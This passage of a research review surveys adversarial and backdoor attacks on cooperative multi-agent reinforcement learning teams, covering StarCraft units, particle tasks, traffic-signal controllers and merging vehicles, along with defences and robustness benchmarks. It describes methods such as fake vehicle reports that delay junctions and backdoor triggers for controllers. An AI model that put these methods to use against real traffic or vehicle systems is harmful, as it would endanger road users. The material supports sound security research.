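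On HalfCheetah 6x1, at a budget of 0.05, this method reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed agents, 80% more than choosing agents at random and 35% more than choosing them greedily. The greedy attacker tries every option and picks the agents that bring the predicted next state closest to failure, but in most cases it did worse than attacking the best fixed agents.

This result reflects bad choices rather than a disadvantage of roaming. The greedy method already checks every possible next step, so the learned method's advantage must come from later steps. The learned method may keep pushing the same joint long enough to unbalance the body, but the experiments don't test this.

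The attacks were less effective in the particle task. The task has three agents, and Pham and colleagues attacked either two or all of them, never just one. With two compromised, c-MBA lowered the team's reward only slightly more than random noise did. The adversarial policy in the adapted attack never learned to lower the reward effectively.

### Reading a loss of reward

The comparison in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* does include single-agent attacks on particle teams. These are the average rewards when the attacks intervene at every step, with ordinary QMIX teams in the middle columns and teams hardened by ROMANCE on the right:

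| Attack | Spread | Reference | Spread, ROMANCE | Reference, ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −547.0 | −9.7 | −596.1 | −11.1 |
| Lin and colleagues (one fixed agent) | −968.3 | −35.1 | −953.3 | −33.7 |
| AMI (one fixed agent) | −1,006.2 | −36.8 | −972.2 | −34.3 |
| AMCA (chosen agents) | −1,018.5 | −36.6 | −971.6 | −34.4 |
| MASafe (noise for all agents) | −1,056.9 | −37.7 | −1,006.1 | −35.0 |
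| AdapAM (one chosen agent) | −1,059.5 | −38.8 | −1,024.2 | −36.5 |

QMIX chooses from a finite list of actions, so these results test what happens without a winner but not what happens with continuous actions.

Percentage losses are a misleading way to compare harm across tasks, because they depend on where the designers of each task put zero. AdapAM lowers the reward by 512.5 points on spread, which is 94% of its starting magnitude of 547, and by 29.1 points on reference, which is 299% of its starting magnitude of 9.7. These percentages make the attack look three times as harmful on reference. But giving the team a fixed bonus for every game of spread would change the percentage without changing how the agents move. With a bonus of 2,000 points, the reward would fall from 1,453 to 940.5, a loss of 35%. With a bonus of 600, it would fall from 53 to −459.5, a loss of 967%.

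Zero is also an odd reference point for these tasks. A team on spread could score zero only if it covered every landmark from the first moment, and the agents need time to get there. A better-trained team scores closer to zero before the attack, so the same damage produces a larger percentage change. Some versions of the particle tasks penalise squared distance, so an agent that ends up twice as far from its landmark loses four times as many points. Equally bad navigation could therefore double the penalty in one task and quadruple it in another.

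A more meaningful measure compares the loss with the gap between the intact team and a useless one, for example a team that acts at random:

$$D = \frac{R_{clean} - R_{attack}}{R_{clean} - R_{useless}}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward leaves $D$ unchanged because the constant cancels in both differences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor also leaves it unchanged. On spread, AdapAM would have destroyed 93% of what the team had learned to do if a useless team scored −1,100, but 21% if a useless team scored −3,000. The comparison includes no such team, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether one compromised agent caused a collapse on spread or only a serious loss.

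The attacks can still be compared on the same task because they start from the same baseline. Lin and colleagues' attack on one fixed agent caused a loss 82% as large as AdapAM's on spread and 87% as large on reference. On the StarCraft maps, measured by reward instead of wins, its loss was only 52% as large on 8m and 58% as large on 1c3s5z. Choosing the target therefore seems to matter less in these particle tasks, which makes sense for a team of two or three agents with similar jobs.

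In the table, the team hardened with ROMANCE's training scored 35 points more on spread than the ordinary team under AdapAM, but 49 points less when nobody attacked. On reference, it scored 2.3 points more under attack and 1.3 points less without one.

AdapAM's false observations were fairly large for a particle task, changing any one number by up to about 0.13 on spread. A detector of abnormal actions had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.63 on spread and 0.71 on reference, but only 0.36 and 0.39 on the two largest StarCraft maps. A misbehaving agent seems to stand out more in a small team, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

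AMCA's own paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space*, reports that AMCA had stronger effects than earlier attacks against two training algorithms in three environments, two of them related to industry. In the particle tasks here, AMCA did about as much damage as AMI.

### Small errors in a chase

*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) tested an attack in a continuous-action particle task where a team of predators chases prey. At every step, the attack picks one predator at random and alters each number in its observation by up to 0.02, then each number in the resulting action by up to 0.05. This white-box attack uses gradients from both the policy and the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The two training algorithms were MADDPG and FACMAC, which combines MADDPG with a mixing network like QMIX's.

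| Team | No attack | Random observation noise, one agent | SAJA, one agent | Loss under SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators, FACMAC | 194.7 | 186.1 | 184.6 | 5.2% |
| Three predators, MADDPG | 134.6 | 130.6 | 131.0 | 2.6% |
| Six predators, FACMAC | 311.6 | 307.7 | 307.4 | 1.3% |
| Six predators, MADDPG | 33.7 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 2.4% |

None of these teams came close to collapsing. Rewards varied so much between games that, even with 2,500 games per result, only the 5.2% loss is clearly larger than chance could produce. In that case, random noise reduced the reward nearly as much as the optimised attack did. Attacking all three predators on that team reduced the reward by only 9.9%.

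The tight budget probably explains much of this. SAJA's limit on observations is less than a sixth of the change that AdapAM typically made on spread, and a predator that steers slightly wrong still chases the prey. The attacker also changes targets at random, so it can't build on an earlier mistake. The experiment shows that these teams tolerate small errors by one member at a time, but it didn't test them with a member that an attacker controls completely.

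Guo and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make a team more vulnerable. Among MADDPG teams with three predators, the three hardened teams lost 3.9% to 5.1% of their reward under attack, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary team. But the team hardened with a method called PAAD still earned more under attack than the ordinary team. Its reward fell from 140.4 to 134.7, while the ordinary team's fell from 134.6 to 131.0. The PAAD team's percentage loss was larger partly because it started from a higher score.

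*BLAST* (2025) studies a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with one agent's training so that it misbehaves later. In Pursuit, another chase task, agents earn individual rewards for helping to catch evaders, and the team's reward is their average. During the attack in one game, the rewards of all the other agents also fell, and most didn't recover quickly when it ended. The team therefore lost more than the compromised agent's own contribution, which a single shared score would not have shown.

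### Harm outside the reward

A team's reward can also stay high while its behaviour becomes dangerous. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams that learn to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Their attack first looks for the action $u^i$ that would do the most harm even if the teammates responded well:

$$\max_{u^i}\ \min_{\nu}\ Q_c\big(s,\, u^i,\, \mathbf{u}^{-i} + \nu\big).$$

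$Q_c$ is the predicted safety cost, and $\nu$ is a small correction by the teammates. The attacker then searches for a false observation, within its budget, that moves the compromised agent's action as close as possible to $u^i$. Another version uses the predicted reward instead of the cost to keep the team's performance high.

In one task, six agents control simulated robot hands that must turn objects. In the results below, one randomly chosen agent is compromised, the budget is 0.06, and the attack is the version that targets the safety cost. All four algorithms are designed for safe cooperative learning.

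| Algorithm | Reward, clean | Reward, attacked | Safety cost, clean | Safety cost, random noise | Safety cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 530.2 | 66.1 | 95.8 | 106.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 619.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 640.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 544.0 | 26.9 | 37.4 | 35.3 |

The attack raised the safety cost by 61% for MACPO and by 83% for WCMASAC. For MAPPO-Lag, the safety cost rose from zero, so the percentage increase is undefined. The reward also rose slightly in every case, so the attack would count as a failure by the measure used in the other experiments. Both can rise together because safety limits usually reduce a team's reward, and an agent that breaks them can work faster.

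Random noise alone caused nearly three quarters of MACPO's cost increase, and it raised HASAC-Lag's cost slightly more than this attack did. The optimisation clearly mattered for MAPPO-Lag, where noise had no effect even with three agents compromised, while the attack on three agents raised the cost to 21.4. Zhu and colleagues suggest that operators compare predicted and observed safety costs while the team is working, because monitoring only the reward would miss this kind of attack.

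## Traffic signals and connected vehicles

In road traffic, an attack adds seconds of waiting or causes collisions, which are easier to interpret than a lower reward in a particle task. Researchers have attacked junctions that control their own traffic lights and connected vehicles that coordinate by radio, but only in simulators.

The attacker is often an outsider, such as a driver whose car sends false data to a junction's traffic light. This is still an observation attack, and the junction is the compromised agent, because its own policy picks the harmful action. But a car can usually falsify only a small part of what the junction observes, while the attackers in StarCraft could alter any value in a unit's observation.

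### How junctions and vehicles learn to coordinate

An agent at a junction chooses between phases, which are combinations of green lights that let traffic through without conflict. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, describe a typical design. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length in each of eight lanes and the time that the first vehicle in each queue has waited. It then picks one of eight phases. If the phase changes, three of the ten seconds go to a yellow light. The reward is

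$$r_t = \frac{W_{t-1} - W_t}{200} + \frac{L_{t-1} - L_t}{40},$$

where $W$ is the total waiting time in seconds of the vehicles at the front of the queues and $L$ is the total number of queueing vehicles. If $W$ falls by 40 seconds and $L$ by four vehicles, the reward is $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. The controller learns to give green to the lanes where it will clear the most waiting, and it has to trust the queue lengths it receives.

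In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Sayin and Ahmed (2025) train a team of nine signal controllers, one for each junction in a three-by-three block of central Athens. They train the controllers centrally, and each one then acts on its own. The junctions affect one another because the vehicles one releases soon arrive at the next.

Traffic signals can get queue lengths from cameras and sensors in the road, or from radio messages that connected vehicles send to announce their presence. Most attacks on learned signal controllers falsify these messages.

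Connected vehicles can also use shared information to coordinate. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trains four vehicles to merge where a slip road joins a highway. Each vehicle observes its own position and speed and those of up to four neighbours, and its policy outputs an acceleration. The vehicles earn reward for merging quickly and driving at a suitable speed, and lose reward for collisions. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) uses discrete actions instead. A vehicle can change to the left or right lane, or stay in its lane at one of several throttle settings.

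### Early attacks on learned signals

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) attacked a team of 30 junctions on a map of Monaco in SUMO, a simulator that models every vehicle individually. The junctions had learned with MA2C, an algorithm in which neighbouring junctions communicate and nearby rewards count for more than distant ones.

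Of the 493 vehicles in the simulation, 30 belonged to a group that wanted to shorten its own trips. Each of them could pretend to be up to ten vehicles, for example by using several digital certificates. The vehicles learned what to report by reinforcement learning, without access to the junctions' policies. Qu and colleagues compared this with simple rules, and repeated each experiment with five random choices of the 30 vehicles:

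| Number of vehicles that each colluder reports | Colluders' average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One (the truth) | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| A random number from 0 to 10 | 3.1 s | 34.7 s |
| Always five | 4.6 s | 34.5 s |
| Always ten | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| A number chosen by the learned policy | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

The learned attack reduced the colluders' waiting time by 92.5% and raised everyone else's by 62%. In total, the 30 colluders waited about 425 seconds less, while the other 463 vehicles waited about 7,200 seconds more, about 17 times the amount the colluders saved.

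Most of this harm didn't require any learning. Always reporting ten vehicles added 12.3 seconds to the other vehicles' average wait, and the learned policy added 15.6. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was over 12 seconds for both attacks. The learned policy mainly helped the colluders avoid competing with each other when they approached the same junction from different directions. A crude attack also caused most of the harm on 2s3z, where a Stalker acting at random was nearly enough to lose every game.

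Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, studied both false reports from vehicles and attacks on the controller's input. They used the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which the StarCraft attacks also built on. They attacked several learned controllers at a single junction and at several junctions, and congestion increased whether or not the attacker had access to the weights.

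*Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)* (2022), a project summary, reports that JSMA had to change at least 40% of the input's features to mislead the controller. For a controller that receives 16 numbers, that would be at least seven. A car that can only misreport the queue on its own road couldn't change that many, but it can make much larger changes to the few numbers it controls.

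### False reports about one road into a junction

Saleh and colleagues tested this at a single junction in Cologne, again in SUMO. Their attacker can add invented vehicles to the two lanes of one approach, meaning one of the four roads that lead into the junction. It can't remove real vehicles or change any data about the other approaches. It observes only its own approach and which phase the controller picks, and it uses these to train a copy of the policy. The table gives the average waiting time of all vehicles:

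| Attack | Up to 10 invented vehicles per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random number of invented vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Guided by a copy trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Guided by a copy trained on all four approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The attacker that always reported the maximum did at least as much damage as those that had trained a copy of the controller, even though it knew nothing about the controller. In a separate comparison, an attacker with full access to the weights raised the wait to 17.0 seconds at the ten-vehicle limit. An attacker that can only lengthen one queue gains little from studying the controller, because the most harmful report is usually the longest queue it can claim. Access to the weights would matter if the attacker could change any number in either direction,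 and such an attack raised the wait to 56.4 seconds.

Saleh and colleagues say random reports are weak because they spread the budget instead of concentrating it. A simpler explanation is that random reports contain fewer invented vehicles. If the random attack draws evenly from zero to 20, it adds ten vehicles per lane on average. The random attack caused a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds for always adding ten. In Monaco, too, random reports from zero to ten delayed other vehicles by about as much as a constant report of five.

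The controller gives too much green time to the approach with the false queue, which delays traffic on the others. That approach's share of green time rose from 46% without an attack to 66% with ten invented vehicles per lane and 72% with 20. With ten, the wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The wait on the attacker's own approach fell by only half a second because it was already just 2.2 seconds. An attacker who wanted to save time would have little reason to do this at such a quiet junction, whereas the colluders in Monaco saved 14 seconds each.

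Even under attack, this controller did better than a fixed-time plan, which changes the lights on a set schedule and gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds. Taking that plan as the useless reference in the measure $D$ from the previous section gives

$$D = \frac{27.2 - 5.3}{38.9 - 5.3} \approx 65\%$$

for the attack with up to 20 invented vehicles per lane, and 30% for the one with up to ten. The attack therefore removed between a third and two thirds of the benefit of learning, but the junction didn't collapse. Only the attack that could change any number made it worse than the fixed plan. A better fixed plan would raise these percentages, since there would be less benefit to lose.

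The main controller in these tests was also more vulnerable than most. When Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way, ten invented vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The attack also worked at other traffic levels. Up to 20 invented vehicles per lane added 18 seconds to the wait both with 20% less traffic than normal and with 20% more. This multiplied the wait by 7.1 in the lighter traffic and by 3.2 in the heavier traffic, a difference that arises only because vehicles normally wait so little when traffic is light.

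Choosing when to send false reports didn't help the attacker here. One rule that Saleh and colleagues tested sent them only at moments it classed as critical, about 4% of all steps, and left the average wait unchanged. The rule's threshold may have suited this controller badly, so well-timed reports could still work. But timing may matter less for traffic signals, because a wrong phase lasts only ten seconds and the controller can correct it at its next decision, whereas a Marine that dies early in a battle is lost for the rest of it.

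An attacker might need ten false identities to invent ten vehicles, or control of a device that reports for the whole approach. *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Feng, Li and Zhu, 2025) studies a system in which one identity is enough, because connected vehicles also report the other vehicles their sensors detect. Without access to the controller's policy, the attacker trained a single fake vehicle along with the vehicles it supposedly detected. This raised the average delay at a learned signal controller by 62.5%.

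An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the controller in advance. In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023), a car triggers the backdoor by driving in an unusual way, and the controller then stops taking every vehicle's waiting time into account.

### Whether harm spreads between junctions

An experiment with a single junction can't show whether an attack on one agent harms the rest of its team. Suppose three junctions, A, B and C, lie along a main road, and false reports make B give most of its green time to an almost empty side street. If the road from A to B gains six more vehicles per minute than it loses and has room for 30 more, it will be full after five minutes. Vehicles at A then can't move toward B on green, even though A receives accurate data. C gets fewer vehicles than usual, so drivers there may wait less. An average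 over the network would combine the extra delay at A and B with the time saved at C.

Junctions that communicate could also pass the false data on directly. The junctions in Monaco communicated with their neighbours, so a fake queue at one might have affected the next one's decisions before any real traffic did.

To measure the spread, researchers would have to falsify the data at one junction and record the waiting time at each of the others. In the Monaco experiment, the 30 colluders drove across the map and could send false reports at every junction on their way, and Qu and colleagues averaged the waiting times of all other vehicles. The 62% increase may therefore come partly from junctions that received only accurate reports, or entirely from junctions that the colluders passed through.

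Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, simulated four neighbouring junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using real traffic data. At each junction, the attack added invented vehicles to the count for a randomly chosen phase, with the average number ranging from one to five. As the false counts grew, more vehicles had to stop during both peak and off-peak times. A fixed-time signal plan was unaffected because it doesn't use vehicle counts.

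All four junctions received false counts, so this experiment doesn't measure the spread either. The junctions also learned and acted independently, so they were closer to four separate controllers on the same road than to a team. Each trained for only 2,000 steps (ten episodes of 200), compared with 100,000 for the controller in Cologne, and such brief training might make a policy unusually fragile.

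Stern and Kiani, like Saleh and colleagues, leave the effects on larger networks to future work. As of October 2026, the experiments had shown that outsiders can delay traffic across a network of signals with learned controllers, but not how much one deceived junction harms the rest of its team.

### Defences for learned signals

Haydari and colleagues tested a detector for false inputs. It combines several methods, including an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal inputs that makes larger errors on unusual ones. The detector adds up evidence over time instead of judging each input separately. A standard way to do this is the cumulative sum

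$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + a_t - k),$$

where $a_t$ measures how unusual the current input is and $k$ is slightly above its normal value. The detector raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes a threshold.

For example, suppose $a_t$ is normally about 1.0, an attack raises it to 1.3, and $k$ is 1.1. A single value of 1.3 could easily occur by chance, but during an attack $g_t$ grows by 0.2 per step and reaches a threshold of 2 after ten steps, or 100 seconds with one decision every ten seconds. A lower threshold would detect the attack sooner but cause more false alarms. The combined detector performed best across all the attacks and controllers that Haydari and colleagues tried.

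An alarm can't shorten queues unless the junction has another way to choose its phases. It can fall back on a fixed-time plan, which Stern calls "bulletproof" in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from CCAT, the research centre that supported the Minnesota study. But at the junction in Cologne, switching to the fixed plan would have raised the average wait from 27.2 seconds under attack to 38.9 seconds, so it would have been better to keep using the controller under attack.

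Stern proposes that junctions compare their vehicle counts. If eight vehicles leave one junction towards the next, and the next receives reports of 28, about 20 of them are probably fake. The Minnesota simulations didn't include this check, and it would work less well where vehicles can join the road between the two junctions.

Saleh and colleagues suggest rejecting reports of queues that grow faster than is physically possible. This filter would catch a sudden jump of 20 vehicles but might miss a false queue that grows slowly. They rightly recommend testing any such filter against an attacker that adapts to it.

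Qu and colleagues recommend stricter certificates for connected vehicles, real-time anomaly detection and frequent changes to the junctions' policies. They reason that the 1,000 training episodes an attacker needs would take at least a year of real driving. Stricter certificates seem promising because they limit how many vehicles a car can pretend to be. Changing policies frequently would achieve much less, because an attacker that always reports ten vehicles doesn't need to learn anything about the policies.

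Training on more varied traffic is another option. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) describes a method that searches for the hardest mixtures of traffic demand and trains the junction controllers on them. For PPO controllers in a simulation of Monaco, it cut queue length by 74% in the worst case and 75% in the average case. Since average performance improved just as much, the original controllers were probably poor in general, not only in unusual traffic.

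The method also prepares junctions for real heavy traffic, about which they receive accurate data. A fake queue is a different problem because the attacker wants the junction to serve it quickly.

### One vehicle that misjudges its neighbour

Shi and colleagues tested a true team with one compromised member. In their merging task, one of four vehicles misperceives the position and speed of a neighbour, while the other three observe everything correctly. The simulation picks the compromised vehicle and the misperceived neighbour at random. A separate adversarial agent, which receives every vehicle's observations, chooses the size of the errors, and its reward is the negative of the team's total reward.

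In one test, vehicle 4 perceived vehicle 2 as farther ahead and faster than it was. Vehicle 4 didn't leave enough space, and the two collided two time steps later. Vehicle 2 was harmed although its own observations were accurate. In another test, the adversary made vehicle 2 seem closer and slower, so vehicle 4 braked unnecessarily. Vehicles 1 and 3, which the adversary had not attacked, then braked as well, and vehicle 3 reached the merging point far behind vehicle 2.

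A team without errors had an average collision rate of 11.3%. With adversarial errors, a team given ordinary training had a rate of 22.9%, even though it had practised with such errors. The researchers deliberately made the task difficult, with small gaps between vehicles and varied starting speeds, so these rates don't indicate how often real vehicles would collide.

The defence gives each vehicle a memory of recent observations, which it uses to estimate whether its view of a neighbour is wrong and where that neighbour really is. A real car can't jump six metres sideways from one moment to the next or keep accelerating without reason, so false data often conflict with recent observations. In one analysis, the defence found 9,296 of 9,708 errors and raised 37 false alarms in almost 60,000 normal cases. It reduced the average error in a neighbour's position from 9.1 to 3.4 metres. Teams with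 this defence had an average collision rate of 12.5% under attack, close to the 11.3% without errors.

Shi and colleagues then took the best of six trained policies for each method and trained a new adversary against it. These are the collision rates:

| Training method | No errors | Random errors | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with adversarial errors | 13.1% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
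| Improved training without memory | 10.1% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| Improved training with memory | 2.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% |

The paper describes the defended team's decline under the new adversary as marginal, but the team's collision rate was about four times as high as it was without errors. The defended team still had fewer collisions under attack than the ordinary team had when it was not attacked. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from better driving in general, and one vehicle's false observations still do considerable harm.

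For the two improved methods, random errors caused about as many collisions as the adversary did, or more. The adversary had learned to reduce reward, which it could do by delaying the vehicles as well as by making them crash. Against another ordinary team, which had trained with random errors, an adversary increased merging time by 6% while the collision rate fell from 21.2% to 18.4%. An adversary rewarded only for collisions might cause more of them, so these rates may understate the danger.

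### A safety controller under the learned policy

Zhang and colleagues put a separate controller between the learned policy and the vehicle. The policy picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the controller plans the steering and acceleration. It may deviate from the policy's choice to keep a safe distance. For another vehicle at a distance of $\Delta x$ along the road and $\Delta y$ across it, the planned movement has to satisfy

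$$\Big(\frac{\Delta x}{a v}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta y}{b v}\Big)^2 \geq 1,$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's own speed, and $a$ and $b$ set the length and width of the protected area. This keeps other vehicles outside an ellipse that grows with speed. To allow for false observations, the controller enforces the rule for every position that the other vehicle could have, given a maximum error. If the ellipse extends ten metres ahead and positions may be wrong by three, the observed gap has to be at least about 13 metres.

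They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, three connected vehicles cross a junction while two human-driven ones run a red light. The errors in the observed positions and speeds were random or roughly constant, and no attacker optimised them. Some tests changed how others perceived certain vehicles for a whole episode, while others affected all vehicles for part of one. The table gives the number of collisions in 50 episodes:

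| Control method | No errors | Random errors | Errors about certain vehicles | Errors about all vehicles for a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without a safety layer | 33 | 41 | 36 | 30 |
| Learned policy with a simpler safety layer | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rule-based planner with a robust controller | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Learned policy with the new controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with robust training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

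The unprotected team had 33 collisions even without errors, so its results can't show how a working team fails when someone deceives a member. The errors made little consistent difference to this team. The safety controller prevented every collision, with or without robust training. Robust training raised the vehicles' efficiency score by about 4% at the junction but brought no clear benefit on a highway.

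Including the highway tests, the full method had no collisions in 400 episodes. With so few episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, far too high for real traffic. The safety guarantee also depends on the assumed maximum error. An attacker who shifts a vehicle's reported position by 20 metres would defeat a controller that allows for errors of up to three metres. Shi and colleagues suggest combining their own method with a safety check. The two would complement each other well because a memory-based detector notices large errors most easily.

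The cars that Standen and colleagues attacked had neither protection. Altered messages made collisions almost a hundred times as common, although the attacker could choose which cars to deceive and when.

### Evidence from real roads

None of these studies attacked a learned controller on a real road. According to CCAT, Stern considers it only a matter of time before learned controllers run real signals. Stern and Kiani cite evidence that ordinary traffic systems are open to attack. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in over 40 US cities that let false sensor data reach traffic signals, and in 2017 attackers disabled traffic cameras in Washington, DC. Someone could therefore send false data to a real junction, but these cases don't show how a learned team would respond.

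Evidence about cooperating vehicles is equally limited. *SafeCoop* (2025) studies false messages between cars controlled by language models instead of reinforcement learning. It also relies on the CARLA simulator and calls for tests with real vehicles. Stern and Kiani point out that connected and automated vehicles are not yet widely used. Simulations of these attacks therefore have to assume how many vehicles will send data and how much a junction will rely on it, and both assumptions affect how much harm a false report can do.

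## Testing which learning algorithms withstand attack

Most researchers who design an attack test it on teams trained with one algorithm, usually QMIX or MAPPO. Their results show that such a team can collapse, but not whether a different algorithm would have prevented it. To find out, researchers have to run the same attack on teams trained with different algorithms.

### QMIX and MAPPO under the same three tests

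*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced MARLSafe, a set of three tests that interfere with a team's observations, actions and rewards. The researchers applied them to QMIX and MAPPO on two StarCraft maps, 2s3z and a modified map called 11m with 11 Marines on each side. Each result is based on 32 games.

The first test, which they call the state test, uses the fast gradient sign method with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05:

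$$\tilde{o} = o - \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o Z(u^*)\big),$$

where $Z(u^*)$ is the network's output for the action the agent currently prefers. The attack lowers that output as far as one step within the budget allows.

MASafe, the random-noise baseline in the AdapAM comparison, is apparently named after MARLSafe. But MARLSafe's own state test uses FGSM, whose small changes add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel. In a linear model with 96 inputs and equal weights, random changes typically have an effect $\sqrt{96}$ (almost ten) times smaller than FGSM's. MASafe's results therefore don't show what MARLSafe's test would do.

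The paper doesn't specify how many agents receive altered observations, though its description of the games suggests that the whole team does. If so, QMIX's fall to 9.4% on 2s3z is not comparable to the collapse Lin and colleagues caused by attacking one Stalker.

The action test compromises exactly one agent. The attacker controls the first unit, a Stalker on the 2s3z map, and trains it by reinforcement learning while its teammates' policies stay fixed. This "traitor" is rewarded when its allies take damage or die and penalized when enemies do. It receives only its own observations.

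In the reward test, the attacker reverses the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training game, so the team loses points for its most successful moments, such as kills and the final victory. All members learn from the same false reward, so the attack affects the whole team.

These are the win rates:

| Map | Algorithm | No attack | State test | Action test | Reward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
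| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

In the reward test, teams mostly learned to flee. A team that never fights earns no reward, so the attacker has none to reverse. On 11m, the QMIX team killed no enemies and lost only about two of its own Marines per game.

One traitor was enough to defeat both algorithms on both maps. On 11m, the traitor hid behind its teammates until they were dead, then walked forward and was killed too. This result is more informative because the ten loyal Marines faced 11 enemies, the same odds as on the standard map 10m_vs_11m. According to the paper, teams trained for those odds win almost every game, so the loss of one Marine's firepower can't alone explain the collapse, although the ten Marines on 11m had never trained to fight without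 their teammate.

The researchers conclude that QMIX withstands a traitor better than MAPPO on 11m because the QMIX team won two of 32 games and the MAPPO team won none. That difference could easily be luck, and the MAPPO team killed more enemies on average in those games, 6.3 against 4.8.

The state test gives much stronger evidence of an advantage for MAPPO. It won 21 games to QMIX's three on 2s3z, and ten to none on 11m. The paper's text puts both algorithms' win rates below 15% in this test, but its table contradicts that for MAPPO. The two algorithms had almost equal win rates without an attack, so a difference in baseline performance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the paper doesn't report repeated training runs, and a second MAPPO team might have been more fragile.

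The agents' own networks have the same structure under both algorithms, so the researchers suspect that the difference comes from the network used only in training, which is QMIX's mixer or MAPPO's critic. The attack itself may also explain part of the difference, because it takes a single gradient step that lowers the preferred action's output without regard to the others. If the outputs for two actions fall from 5.0 and 4.8 to 4.0 and 3.7, the agent still picks the first one and the attack fails. An attack aimed at the gap between the two outputs, like the one in AdapAM, might find more weaknesses in MAPPO, so this test can't settle which algorithm is safer.

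### A comparison of 82,620 tests

The largest comparison so far, which Li et al. presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, took about 230,000 hours of GPU time. They compared MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO in which each agent always has its own network. They left out QMIX and VDN because most of their tasks need continuous actions.

The number of experiments comes from this product:

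$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ configurations} \times 27 \text{ tests} = 82{,}620.$$

Each trained team therefore counts 27 times, which implies 3,060 trained teams. The configurations come from 15 training choices, such as learning rate or network size. Li et al. changed one at a time and left the others at their defaults.

The 18 tasks belong to four environments: a pair of robot hands that handle objects, a swarm of small quadrotors, traffic control, and voltage control in power grids with 6 to 38 agents. All four are simulations based on real robots or real data, though Li et al. call them real-world environments.

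The teams faced 13 types of disturbance. Six affect observations: random noise, a gradient-based attack and a learned attack, each applied either to all agents with a budget of 0.1 or to one agent with a budget of 0.2. Another six affect actions in the same pattern, and the last changes the environment, for example the weight of an object or the number of obstacles. For actions, the budget is the share of the agent's behaviour that comes from the attacker's policy, so a disturbed agent still follows its own policy at least 80% of the time. The exception, described in the appendix, is the learned attack on a single agent, which has full control of that agent's actions.

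These budgets allow more total interference in the tests on all agents than in the tests on one. In the power grid with 38 agents, replacing 10% of every agent's behaviour adds up to 3.8 agents' worth of interference, 19 times as much as replacing 20% of one agent's. Except in the test with full control, the tests on one agent are much milder than the attacks on StarCraft units.

Li et al. used two measures of how well a team handles each disturbance. Robustness is the reward a team earns while the disturbance continues. Resilience is the reward it earns afterwards, starting from wherever the disturbance left it. In one quadrotor task, two drones under constant observation noise reached roughly the right places but couldn't hold their positions. They recovered once the noise stopped. In another task, the drones coped with extra obstacles but overshot the goal when they started unusually close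 to it, because they accelerated too quickly.

Teams that earned more reward without disturbances also tended to earn more under mild ones, so Li et al. advise developers to deal with small disturbances by simply improving cooperation. The link between the two rewards weakened as the disturbances did more harm, with a correlation of 0.85 between the harm and the weakening.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a team's reward under attack is its clean reward minus the loss. If every team loses only a little, the team that was best before the attack will still be best during it, even if cooperation does nothing to reduce the loss. Developers can use the finding to choose a team for mild conditions, but it doesn't show that better cooperation makes a team lose less.

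### From all agents to one

Li et al. conclude that robustness to disturbances of all agents doesn't carry over to disturbances of one, so a developer who tests only by adding a little noise to every agent's observations would not learn whether the team can withstand a single compromised member.

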